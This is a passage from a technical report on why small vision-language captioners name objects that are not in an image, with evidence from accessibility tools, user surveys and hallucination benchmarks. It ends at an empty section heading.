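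In May, Christensen (2026) wrote in *In-Process is out* that all the feedback from testers of the feature had described very poor quality and, worse, inaccuracy. NV Access' *NVDA Roadmap* for 2026 lists on-device description among its long-term priorities. The feature had apparently not returned by the October release, since the highlights in NV Access' *NVDA 2026.3 Released* (2026) do not mention it.

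These reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the testers chose their own images and people are more likely to post an absurd caption than an adequate one. The three captions they reported in the October thread were all for screens or screenshots, so they don't show how the model did on family photographs. One user asked for an accuracy figure, and a developer knew of none for this model.

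Even the individual examples are less certain than they look. The evidence that the WhatsApp image contained no man comes from another AI model's description. The web page might have included a picture of a water bottle, and the captioner describes whatever is under NVDA's focus, which may not be what the user had in mind. The case does show that a captioner with a respectable record on COCO-style photographs can produce fluent descriptions of ordinary scenes when the image is a screen full of text, and that this was bad enough for the developers to withdraw the captioner.

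### A draft for someone who can see the image

Mozilla's 182-million-parameter captioner has the same basic design as the one in NVDA but is used differently. It first appeared in Firefox's PDF editor, where it drafts alternative text when a person adds an image to a document. The person can correct the text before it is added.

Errors are easier to catch in Firefox than in NVDA. A Firefox user who has just inserted a screenshot can see that it does not show a man with a phone, but an NVDA user who hears the same caption has nothing to check it against. Omissions are also easier to repair in Firefox, since the person adding the image knows why it is there. Mozilla expects the writer to supply "missing context and details", and argues that a short, accurate first draft makes this easier. That depends on writers editing the draft, and a busy writer has little reason to edit a caption that is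 accurate but lacks detail.

For the birthday photograph, the Firefox model wrote that a person is standing in front of a cake with candles. The much larger GPT-4o described the cherries, a smiling woman in a grey turtleneck, other people and a probable office. Mozilla considered this much detail overwhelming for alternative text. When asked for one sentence, GPT-4o kept the office, the cake and the smiling woman but dropped the cherries. Mozilla also retrained its own model to simplify the output. Small captioners are therefore brief partly because their developers want them to be, and these developers are selecting details much as the people who wrote the COCO captions did.

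Mozilla eventually wants to offer the feature to people who browse with a screen reader, and nobody would then check the draft. Mozilla planned to skip text-only images already in PDF files, which would avoid some of the failures that NVDA's testers encountered.

Google (2024) says TalkBack, Android's screen reader, used to describe images with a small model called Garcon, which gave short, generic responses and could not specify details such as landmarks or products. Google replaced Garcon on newer phones with Gemini Nano, which also runs on the device. Neither is one of the open models this report covers, but the complaint about Garcon is similar to the one about NVDA's captioner.

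### What blind users say about missing and false information

A developer who cannot fix both errors at once needs to know which one users mind more. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this, although their survey covers only photographs of packaged products such as food and toiletries. In March 2025, they asked 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States how often they encountered various errors with the AI tool they used most, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), with 3 for "rarely" and 4 for "occasionally". Many used large commercial services, so the answers do not measure small models.

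| Kind of caption | Average frequency |
|---|---|
| Accurate, but missing critical information | 3.82 |
| Only partially correct | 3.32 |
| Not accurate | 3.24 |
| Includes extra, incorrect details | 3.01 |
| Completely made up | 2.66 |

The first problem was missing information, which left some captions true but nearly useless to the person holding the item. One person learned that a can held beans but not which kind. Another wanted to know whether a package held pork chops or neck bones, but the tool identified it only as meat.

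The ranking probably understates false information. Someone looking for the variety of beans notices when the caption omits it, but cannot tell from the caption alone whether the variety it gives is right. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked a product caption with a sighted person. Garg and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants, using a prototype to identify common foods, caught only half of its errors.

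False information can also do more harm when it goes unnoticed. One respondent's tool identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. This mistake would only have led him to avoid a safe food, but mistaking peaches for pears could have put him in danger. When safety mattered most, 53.5% of respondents leaned towards human help over AI, and 44.2% did so when accuracy mattered most.

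None of these questions made people choose between a correct caption and a complete one. When invited to advise developers, survey respondents asked for both accuracy and more specific descriptions. Citing older work, Rohrbach and colleagues say that many visually impaired people value correctness over coverage. In an opinion article, the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) criticises vague captions but considers false ones worse, because they break the trust of readers who cannot check them. NV Access seems to have reached a similar view. In its roadmap, it still plans to provide short descriptions, such as "a man holding a hat", and leaves longer ones to online add-ons.

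But an omission can be just as hard to notice as a false object if the user does not know what to look for. Users can tell when a caption lacks a detail they wanted, such as the colour of a lipstick, but not when it leaves out an uneven kerb on the street they are crossing. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Focus Where It Counts* that captions for people with low vision should put the information that matters for safety first. In their example, a human annotator ranked the crosswalk first in a street scene, followed by the traffic light, people and bicycle. The instruction-following model LLaVA described the people first, then the cars and a truck, and mentioned the bicycle only near the end.

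To change this order, Liang and colleagues changed the training captions. They ranked the objects in each image using a program that predicts which ones stand out, then had a 7-billion-parameter model write captions that named the objects in that order. Low-vision participants checked whether the rankings matched their own priorities. This check matters because what stands out to a sighted person may not be what someone with low vision needs to know. For example, Liang and colleagues point out that a sighted person may disregard an obstacle on the ground that a person with low vision could trip over.

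## Why models name objects that are not in the image

Suppose a model describes the invented kitchen photograph as "A woman sitting at a table with a laptop and a phone," but the table has a mug on it and no phone. One possible cause is misperception, in which the vision encoder turns the mug into vectors that resemble those of a phone. Another is the language prior, which may favour "phone" whatever the image shows. Both can produce the same caption, so researchers need other evidence to tell the causes apart.

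The two causes also interact. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "phone" against "mug" are a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{p(\text{phone} \mid v, t)}{p(\text{mug} \mid v, t)} = \frac{p(\text{phone} \mid t)}{p(\text{mug} \mid t)} \times \frac{p(v \mid \text{phone}, t)}{p(v \mid \text{mug}, t)}$$

Here *v* stands for the image vectors and *t* for the words so far. The first ratio on the right is the language prior, and the second compares how well the image fits each word. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the prior favours "phone" by 3 to 1. If the mug is large and sharp, the image might favour "mug" by 30 to 1, making the combined odds 10 to 1 for "mug". If the mug is a blur, the image might favour "mug" by only 2 to 1, making the combined odds 3 to 2 for "phone". Either a better encoder or a weaker prior would correct that caption, so an experiment that reduces hallucination by changing one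 does not show that the other did not contribute to the error.

### Comparing errors with an image model and a language model

Rohrbach and colleagues built two extra models, each with only part of the captioner's information. The image model gives the probability that each COCO object is in the picture, using the same visual features as the captioner. The language model predicts the next word from the previous words alone. Each model gives a score for a false object *w*:

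- **Image consistency** is *P*(*w* | *I*), the probability that the image model gives the object for image *I*.
- **Language consistency** is 1/*R*(*w*), where *R*(*w*) is the word's rank in the language model's predictions. The top word scores 1, the second 1/2, and so on.

In their example, a captioner produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's top three predictions for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". "Fork" therefore has a language consistency of 1 and is not among the image model's predictions, so the language prior is the more likely cause. The scores do not always separate the causes this well. If the caption had ended with a false "bowl", the error would have matched predictions from both models.

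Rohrbach and colleagues removed components from a captioner called TopDown one at a time. The share of false object mentions ranged from 7.5% in the full model to 18.2% in one reduced version. Versions that hallucinated less tended to make errors consistent with the image model, while those that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the language model. Replacing the grid of visual features with a single summary of the image had the largest effect, raising the share of captions with a false object from 14.2% to 25.7%. This fits the Bayesian account, since a model with less visual detail has to rely more on the prior.

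The same shift occurs during training. One captioner's errors matched the language model better early in training and the image model better later. This suggests that the captioner learned to write fluently before it learned to use the image.

An error that matches the image model's prediction may come from a learned association between objects instead of a misread shape. The image model was trained on labelled scenes, so it can learn that forks accompany plates and predict a fork from a plate alone. Image consistency can therefore reflect some of the same associations as the language prior.

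In a second test, Rohrbach and colleagues used an existing division of COCO in which no pair of objects in the test captions had appeared together in the training captions. For example, a captioner might have trained on captions with cats and captions with suitcases, but none with both. TopDown mentioned a false object in 11.3% of these test captions, up from 8.4% on the usual division of COCO. The rate for a simpler captioner without attention rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. Errors also became less consistent with the image model. These results would be expected if decoders complete familiar combinations, although the two test sets contain different images, and harder images could explain some of the rise. One captioner, Neural Baby Talk, improved from 7.4% to 6.2%, but its object detector had trained on images from the test set.

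### Changing the encoder and keeping the decoder

Dai and colleagues tested perception more directly by attaching different image encoders to the same type of text decoder. The three encoders in the table below are all from CLIP and were trained on the same image-text pairs. The last two columns give CHAIR_s, the share of captions that name at least one object not in the image, on COCO and on the NoCaps images that differ most from COCO.

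| Encoder | Parameters | Patch width | COCO | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 84 million | 32 pixels | 17.9% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82 million | 16 pixels | 14.7% | 42.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 290 million | 14 pixels | 11.6% | 33.5% |

Only the comparison between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 isolates the effect of patch size. The two encoders have almost the same number of parameters, but halving the patch width gives ViT-B/16 four times as many patches, so a small object such as the kitchen clock gets more vectors of its own. ViT-L/14 has slightly smaller patches than ViT-B/16 and more than three times as many parameters, so the experiment does not show which of these differences helped.

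An encoder can also do well on familiar images but be unreliable on others. A 60-million-parameter encoder built around an object detector had a CHAIR_s of 12.9% on COCO, better than ViT-B/16, but 41.1% on the unfamiliar images, about the same as ViT-B/16. The detector had trained on COCO and on Visual Genome, another labelled set of photographs, and it passes on only the objects it detects. If it gets one wrong, the decoder has little other visual information to correct it.

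Even with ViT-L/14, a third of the captions for unfamiliar images contained a false object. Dai and colleagues kept this encoder design and trained the model on more image-text pairs before the usual COCO training. CHAIR_s on unfamiliar images fell from 33.5% to 13.9% with captions from Visual Genome, and to 14.5% with three million pairs from the web. Both improvements are larger than the one from changing ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14.

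Visual Genome's captions are short, and each describes one part of an image, such as "The water is calm." After a model was trained on them, the share of its object mentions that were false fell from 24.2% to 9.0% on NoCaps. It also named 0.24 fewer objects per caption, but that alone would not lower the share that were false. Before this training, the encoder's output probably contained much of the necessary information, and the decoder had not learned to turn it into the right words. This failure to connect vision to language can look like either misperception or a strong prior. The extra training may also have improved the encoder.

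### Frequent objects and their usual companions

If the prior matters, models should hallucinate objects that captions often mention, especially alongside the objects actually in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that furniture made up 20–50% of hallucinated objects, depending on the captioner. The word "sitting" often came before a hallucinated "table", and "laying" before a hallucinated "bed". The captioners also named absent laptops in pictures of cats and absent chairs in pictures of dogs.

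Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured this pattern in instruction-following models with a hit ratio:

$$\text{HR}_A@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{Hit}@k(i)}{\text{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

For each image *i*, the hit ratio is the fraction of hallucinated objects in the caption that are among the *k* most frequent objects in COCO. The formula averages this fraction over *n* images. If a caption's hallucinated objects are a chair, a cup and a toaster, and only the chair and the cup are in the top ten, its hit ratio for *k* = 10 is 2/3.

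On average, 42% to 55% of the objects hallucinated by the four models tested, depending on the model, were among the ten most frequent in COCO. For images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

Half of the false mentions is a large share for ten objects out of 80, but it does not show that models are more likely to be wrong about frequent objects. Suppose a model mentions chairs 400 times and toasters 10 times, and 10% of each are false. It has hallucinated 40 chairs and one toaster, although it is equally reliable about both. Ruling this out would require comparing the top ten's share of false mentions with its share of all mentions, which Li and colleagues do not report. Frequent objects are also present in more images, which leaves fewer chances to mention them falsely and lowers their share of false mentions.

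The same study includes a fairer test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which does not depend on which objects a model mentions. The model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are either picked at random, the most frequent in the dataset, or those that most often appear with the objects in the image. If frequency and association did not matter, the rate of false "yes" answers would be the same for all three groups.

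The published scores are enough to calculate those rates. Because half of the objects are present, the false "yes" rate is 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy, where recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms. The first two rows below use scores from Li and colleagues. The others use scores from *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested vision-language models built on language models of about 7 billion parameters.

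| Model | Random absent object | Frequent absent object | Usual companion of a present object |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (13B language model) | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B language model) | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 18% | 22% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Qwen-VL (7B) | 3% | 4% | 8% |

The rate rises from left to right in every row, so both frequency and association seem to increase false answers. Some of the rise may come from missing labels. A photo of a dining room is more likely to contain a chair that COCO's annotators missed than a surfboard they missed, and a model that correctly says "yes" to the chair would be marked wrong.

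POPE also does not show where in the model the association arises, because encoders learn from captioned images too. *ReactBench* (2026), a benchmark that deletes an object from a photograph and checks whether models still report it, cannot show this either. To sort the errors, it gives a language model instructions that already state that co-occurrence caused them, so the language model only chooses the type of association, such as an object and its usual part, or a scene and its usual contents.

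### How training for CIDEr rewards guessing

Developers can also accidentally strengthen a model's tendency to guess. After initial training, they train some captioners again to raise their CIDEr score, usually with a reinforcement learning method called self-critical sequence training. The model samples a caption, and a program compares its CIDEr score with that of the caption from greedy decoding. If the sampled caption scores higher, training makes its words more probable, and if it scores lower, less probable. The program calculates both scores by comparing the captions with human captions, without using the image.

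Suppose a model could add "and a mouse" to a caption about a laptop. Let *p* be the probability that the human writers mentioned a mouse. The addition raises the score by *g* if they did and lowers it by *c* if they did not. On average, it pays to guess whenever

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

If *g* is 0.20 and *c* is 0.05 (invented values), the model gains by mentioning a mouse whenever the chance of a match is above 0.2, even though most guesses near that threshold would be wrong.

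Dai and colleagues compared captioners before and after CIDEr training. For VinVL-Base, the CIDEr score on unfamiliar images rose from 83.1 to 87.5, but the share of captions with a false object also rose, from 21.2% to 32.1%. On COCO, that share rose only from 10.0% to 10.9%. For OFA-Large, it fell from 8.9% to 8.1% on COCO but rose from 10.2% to 12.4% on unfamiliar images. In one example, a photograph of a dresser, OFA described "a bunch of drawers" before the training and a nonexistent mirror on top after it.

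If the training encourages guessing, that could explain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, since guesses based on COCO are more often right for images like those in COCO. In the older study by Rohrbach and colleagues, the same kind of training raised TopDown's hallucination rate from 8.4% to 13.6%, but lowered the simplest captioner's rate from 15.4% to 14.4%.

This cause applies only to models trained with CIDEr as a reward. The BLIP models that Dai and colleagues tested were not trained this way, and ordinary instruction tuning does not use that reward. A developer who fine-tunes a small captioner to do well on COCO's leaderboard could still bring the problem back.

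### Testing the parts of an instruction-following model

Two studies tested LLaVA's encoder and language model separately and reached opposite conclusions. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced each image with a written list of its objects and asked LLaVA-7B's language model the POPE questions. It got at least 99.7% right, compared with 85.1–87.4% for the complete model with the image. They concluded that the encoder or the connector causes most hallucination.

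But finding "chair" in a written list is close to a look-up task. The test shows that the prior does not override complete, unambiguous evidence, whereas an image often gives only partial evidence. The language model was also much less reliable on harder questions. Given correct written information, it correctly answered 68.3% of questions about attributes and 63.2% about relations. The complete model with the image scored 64.7% and 67.6%.

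Jing and colleagues also tested CLIP, the source of LLaVA's image encoder, by comparing images with sentences such as "There is a chair in the image." CLIP was right 83.3% of the time when the absent object was chosen at random and 86.0% when it was one that often appears with the objects in the image. LLaVA-13B's accuracy instead fell from 91.3% to 84.3%. This hints that errors about objects that often appear together arise after the encoder, though the two tests are not identical.

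Ren and colleagues blame the language prior. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and found that CLIP alone got 83% of them right, so they concluded that the encoder had usually detected the object correctly. But CLIP's precision of 83.7% and recall of 98.3% imply that LLaVA had missed an object that was present in about 817 of every 1,000 of these wrong answers. It had reported an absent object in only about 183, and CLIP made the same mistake in about 156 of those, or 85%.

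CLIP mostly made the same mistake as LLaVA on hallucinated objects, but this does not prove misperception either. CLIP gives a similarity score, and the experimenter chooses the cut-off for a "yes". With a low cut-off, CLIP will accept almost everything, which would also explain its high recall. The result also depends on how the score is calculated. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) added a step that parses the caption and improved CLIP's accuracy at recognising captions with false objects by up to 39.6%, without any training. A poor result from CLIP can therefore be due to the test as much as to the encoder.

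Other studies train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain information about which objects are present. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) masked objects in images and found that probes could tell whether an object was present with over 95% accuracy. However, when the model wrote captions, its output scores for absent objects depended on how often they appear with the objects that were present. The information was available inside the model, but the probe results don't show that the model had learned to use it.

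*To See or To Please* (2026) gave nine open models blank images and found a more extreme mismatch. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases, a model's internal vectors clearly distinguished the blank image from the real one, but the model still made up an answer. Detecting that an image is blank is much easier than detecting that a crowded table has no phone on it, so the percentage does not apply to ordinary captions.

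Models can also name absent objects because they misperceive the image. LLaVA, for example, described a bench in a picture of a skateboarder that contained no bench. A probe in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found "bench" in some of the vectors for the image patches, which suggests that the error began before the model wrote about the bench. This single example shows that such errors occur, but not how common they are.

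*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler experiment that doesn't use probes. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote 500 descriptions and was then asked whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. It answered "no" about 10% of the time, and object detectors tended to agree. The encoder's output for an image was the same in both tasks, so in these cases the model could reject the object using visual information it already had when it wrote the description. The descriptions were long, and errors were more common later in captions, where the earlier text can have more influence.

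### Weakening the prior

Ren and colleagues also tried to reduce the prior's influence. At each step, their method runs the model with and without the image and combines the two sets of logits, the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{image}} - \ell_{\text{text}}) = \ell_{\text{text}} + (1+\alpha)(\ell_{\text{image}} - \ell_{\text{text}})$$

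The second form shows the connection with Bayes' rule. The text-only logits stand for the prior, and the difference stands for the evidence from the image. Setting α to 1 doubles the weight of that evidence.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's questions about objects that usually appear together rose from 79.0% to 83.8% with a version that adjusts α at each step. However, the baseline sampled its answers randomly, and larger logits also make sampling less random, which can raise accuracy by itself. Jing and colleagues report 85.1% for an unmodified LLaVA-7B on the same type of question, so some of the gain may depend on the test settings.

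Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, also tested captions. Their method pastes an out-of-place object into the background of an image, such as a fire truck into an underwater scene, and runs the model again. It penalises words whose probabilities hardly change, since they seem to depend little on the image, and boosts visual features that stay stable. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of captions with a false object from 48.3% to 40.4%. The remaining 40.4% is not a measure of misperception, because the method may leave much of the prior in place.

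### Evidence from newer and smaller models

The most detailed test of newer models is in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which used POPE's questions about objects that usually appear together. Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly answered "yes" in 13.1% of cases and InternVL3-8B in 12.6%, so newer models of this size still make the error.

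To find the components responsible, Liu and colleagues added enough noise to the image vectors that the models could only guess. They then restored one component at a time to its state from the normal run and measured how far the answer moved back towards the correct one. Restoring some components helped more when the model had originally been right, while others had a relatively larger effect when it had hallucinated. Turning down the second group cut false "yes" answers by 40–76% across five models and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Turning down random components did not help.

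This is good evidence that processing after the encoder contributes to the error, but the encoder may contribute too. If the image vectors wrongly indicate a chair, later components can pass that mistake on, and turning those components down would still help. The change may also reduce coverage. POPE's accuracy counts both false "yes" and false "no" answers, so if accuracy does not rise when false "yes" answers fall, the model must be answering "no" for more objects that are present.

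The same adjustment reduced false answers about relations by 36–47% in three of the five models but did little to reduce those about attributes in most of the five. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors about relations, like those about objects, come mainly from the prior, while wrong attributes may come from imprecise visual features. On that account, a captioner might place a cat on a table because cats often appear there, and call a blue mug red because its visual features captured the colour poorly.

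Even the newest models can miss a change that conflicts with what they learned in training. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object, and the models detected the missing part in only 40–70% of them. The paper also cites an estimate that most errors in two open models involve visual evidence that the model encoded but did not use.

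Liu and colleagues' models all have at least 7 billion parameters, and they answered yes-or-no questions rather than writing captions. For the smallest models, Dai and colleagues' encoder experiments are a closer match in size, since ViT-B/16 has 82 million parameters and the encoder in the smallest SmolVLM has 93 million. At that scale, finer patches and better encoders probably still reduce hallucinated objects. The effects of frequency and association also seem likely to persist, because they appear in both recurrent captioners from 2018 and instruction-following models with 7 billion parameters. It remains unclear how much the encoder and the prior each contribute to these errors in a model with a few hundred million parameters, and the balance found in a model with a much larger language decoder may not apply.

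## Why longer captions contain more errors

Suppose every object that a caption mentions has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A caption that mentions three objects then has a 14% chance of containing an error, and a caption that mentions ten has a 40% chance. For *n* mentions, each with a chance *p* of being false, the chance of at least one false object is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

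Longer captions mention more objects, so they are more likely to include a false one even if the model is just as accurate about each object. If each mention independently had a 5% chance of being false, CHAIR_s, the share of captions with a false object, would rise with length, while CHAIR_i, the share of object mentions that are false, would stay at about 5%. In practice, some images produce several false objects and others none, so CHAIR_s rises more slowly than it would if errors were independent.

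Results for eight unmodified models fit this arithmetic. Xie and colleagues gave all eight models the same prompt and token limit. They don't state the unit they used for length, but it is presumably the same for every model.

| Model | Average length | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83 | 13.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87 | 7.6% | 20.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 100 | 7.1% | 21.2% |
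| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 144 | 7.1% | 24.6% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 146 | 6.4% | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 158 | 7.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 317 | 9.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 326 | 10.6% | 54.1% |

CHAIR_i shows no clear trend from Qwen2-VL to LLaVA-NeXT, but CHAIR_s rises steadily as the captions get longer. Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, scores worse on CHAIR_s than the much older LLaVA-1.5. A larger share of the objects it names are correct, but its captions are four times as long.

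### Accuracy per object also falls

The two models with the longest captions also have a higher CHAIR_i than the other recent ones, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. A fairer test compares short and long captions from the same model. In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models describe 100 COCO images under three token limits. The unmodified models used greedy decoding, so a lower limit should cut the same caption short.

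| Token limit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: CHAIR_i | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: CHAIR_s | Qwen3-VL-8B: CHAIR_i | Qwen3-VL-8B: CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.4% | 14% | 3.4% | 8% |
| 128 | 8.2% | 28% | 5.8% | 17% |
| 512 | 8.1% | 31% | 9.1% | 45% |

Qwen3-VL's CHAIR_i nearly triples, so the objects it names later are much less reliable. The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much this raises CHAIR_s. With a CHAIR_i of 9.1%, about 6.3 independent mentions per caption would produce a CHAIR_s of 45%. With a CHAIR_i of 3.4%, the same number of mentions would produce about 19%. On this estimate, extra length alone raises Qwen3-VL's CHAIR_s from 8% to 19%, and falling accuracy raises it from there to 45%.

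The token limit also changes which model scores better. Qwen3-VL has a lower CHAIR_s than Qwen2.5-VL at 64 and 128 tokens but a higher one at 512, probably because Qwen2.5-VL's captions usually end sooner. With only 100 images, the gap at 64 tokens could be due to chance.

Longer captions also cover more of the image, but many of the objects they add are false. In *Aligning Attention Distribution to Information Flow for Hallucination Mitigation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the limit from 64 to 512 tokens. LLaVA-1.5's coverage rose from 56.6% to 72.6%, and its CHAIR_i from 8.9% to 16.4%. Ignoring repeated mentions, for every 100 objects in the images, the short captions named about 57 real objects and 6 false ones, and the long captions about 73 and 14. The extra text therefore added 16 real objects and about 9 false ones, so more than a third of the added objects were false.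 The same calculation gives 42% for InstructBLIP and 38% for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B.

### Where the false objects occur

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave each object a position score, calculated by dividing the position of its word in the caption by the caption's length. False objects clustered towards the end of captions.

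*IKOD* (2025) also reports this pattern in eight models tested on 500 COCO images, with false objects appearing 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later than real ones in the same caption. Sun and colleagues found it in 16,000 InstructBLIP captions that people had checked by hand, so it is not just a product of CHAIR's word matching.

The risk that an object mentioned late in a caption is false also depends on how many real objects the model names there, so a cluster of false objects near the end is not enough to measure it. Han, Cho and Hong (2026) calculated this risk directly for 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, treating each sentence as one claim.

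| Sentence | Share of object mentions that are false |
|---|---|
| First | 4.1% |
| Second | 6.8% |
| Third | 9.7% |
| Fourth or later | 17.9% |

An object in the fourth sentence or later was more than four times as likely to be false as one in the first. Some of this difference may come from the images, because models may write more about crowded scenes, and only longer captions have a fourth sentence. The comparisons between token limits do not have this problem. A dedicated captioner that writes one short sentence stops before most of this increase in errors.

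### Fading attention to the image

One explanation is that the image has less influence as the caption grows. When a decoder produces a token, it divides its attention among the image vectors, the request and the caption so far, in shares that add up to 1. Suppose, unrealistically, that every image vector and every token gets an equal share. With 64 image vectors and a request of 20 tokens, the image gets 64/84, or 76%, of the attention for the first token. After 150 tokens of caption, it gets 64/234, or 27%.

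Attention to the image does fall as a model writes more text, though real models do not divide attention equally. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026) tracked a model as it read data from 50 real charts, and attention to the image fell in all 50. Competition from the new text explains only part of this, because in 38 of the charts the image also lost attention relative to the request, which stays the same length.

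Xie and colleagues show that attention to the relevant parts of the image falls as errors become more frequent. *IKOD* found slightly less attention to the image for false objects than for real ones, and *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) describes a caption in which false words mostly appeared at low points in attention. But these comparisons can be misleading because false objects appear later in captions, where attention is lower for all words.

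*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5,000 COCO images. Averaged over whole captions, attention to the image was higher for real objects than for false ones. At most individual positions, however, it was as high or higher for false objects. This reversal is Simpson's paradox, and a table of invented numbers shows how it can happen.

| | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Share of mentions that are early | Average attention |
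|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| False objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

False objects receive more attention to the image than real ones in both parts of the caption, but their overall average is lower because most of them come late, when attention is lower. Models also attend to the image more when they first mention an object, and they repeat real objects more often than false ones, which lowers the average for real objects. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

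*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also found that real and false objects drew similar amounts of attention in the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B that attend most to the image. Similarly, in the chart study, attention at a given position did not indicate whether a data point was correct.

These tests do not fully rule out fading attention to the image as a cause. It could make every late word more likely to be wrong, and comparing words at the same position would not reveal that. Changing the attention is a better test. Xie and colleagues strengthened attention to the image patches that seemed most relevant, which cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s from 48.6% to 32.6% with almost no change in caption length. CHAIR_s fell less for the models that write the longest captions, from 51.6% to 45.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 54.1% to 50.6% for Qwen3.5. Attention to the image therefore seems to contribute, but most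 of the errors in those long captions remained.

Zhao and colleagues found that the text vectors absorb information about the image as they pass through the layers, so the decoder can still have this information when its attention to the image vectors is low. Hiding the image vectors from the later layers hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's predictions. With a method that weakens the language prior, CHAIR_s was 43.8%. It fell to 34.8% when they also increased attention to the text vectors that seemed to hold the most important information. Coverage fell too, from 75.0% to 68.3%, so part of the improvement came from naming fewer objects.

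### Earlier words and earlier errors

Errors may also accumulate because one mistake leads to others, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. For example, after naming a phone that is not in the kitchen, the decoder may go on to add a charger.

Earlier errors in a caption seem to cause later ones. The best evidence comes from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which removed false objects from the second sentence and let the model continue. The sentences that followed contained fewer false objects and more real ones.

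But carry-over cannot explain how the errors begin. In the captions that Han and colleagues analysed, only 4.1% of object mentions in first sentences were false, so most second sentences probably had no earlier error to repeat. Yet the share of false mentions was already higher in second sentences.

Accurate or vague words early in a caption can also mislead the model later. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, describe a caption in which LLaVA-1.5 used the word "several" for a group of people and later gave their number as five. When the researchers hid the first sentence from the model, the most likely number became four. They take this as a sign that the earlier wording had raised the count, but it is a single example.

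### Running out of easy objects

Captions also tend to begin with whatever is easiest to recognise. Feng and colleagues matched the objects in captions of 500 images with their labelled outlines and found that objects mentioned later were smaller on average. In the kitchen, a model would probably name the woman, the table and the laptop first, and the clock, the mug and the cat later. The language prior has more influence when objects are small, so later mentions would be less accurate even if attention to the image never faded.

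Eventually the model may run out of objects it can recognise but still continue the description. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4 in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area and updated the labels to match. With fewer objects available, hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the captions.

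The cropping experiment keeps the request and the amount of text before the first word the same. LLaVA-1.5 also resizes every image to the same number of patches, so cropping does not reduce the image's share of the model's attention. Fading attention and carry-over therefore cannot easily explain why the errors came sooner. However, a model may correctly infer from the edge of a plate that there is a table outside the crop, and mentioning that table would count as an error under the new labels.

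In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues put two sentences describing the image into the request and asked for other details. False objects again appeared earlier in the caption, and earlier still when the request contained more description. The request had already covered the easy objects, so the model had to describe others from the start. This experiment does not rule out fading attention to the image as a cause, because the added sentences also draw attention away from the image.

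Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each image. Only about 30% of the false mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. If errors came mainly from accumulated chance mistakes, the false objects should have varied more between prompts. The repetition suggests that each image has its own set of likely false objects, which a model mentions when it writes for long enough.

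No experiment has measured how much each cause contributes. The cropping and repetition results suggest that a shortage of easy objects is an important cause, and the experiment that removed errors shows that carry-over increases errors further. The evidence that fading attention is a separate cause is weaker, because much of its apparent link with errors comes from position in the caption.

### Whether more detail has to mean more errors

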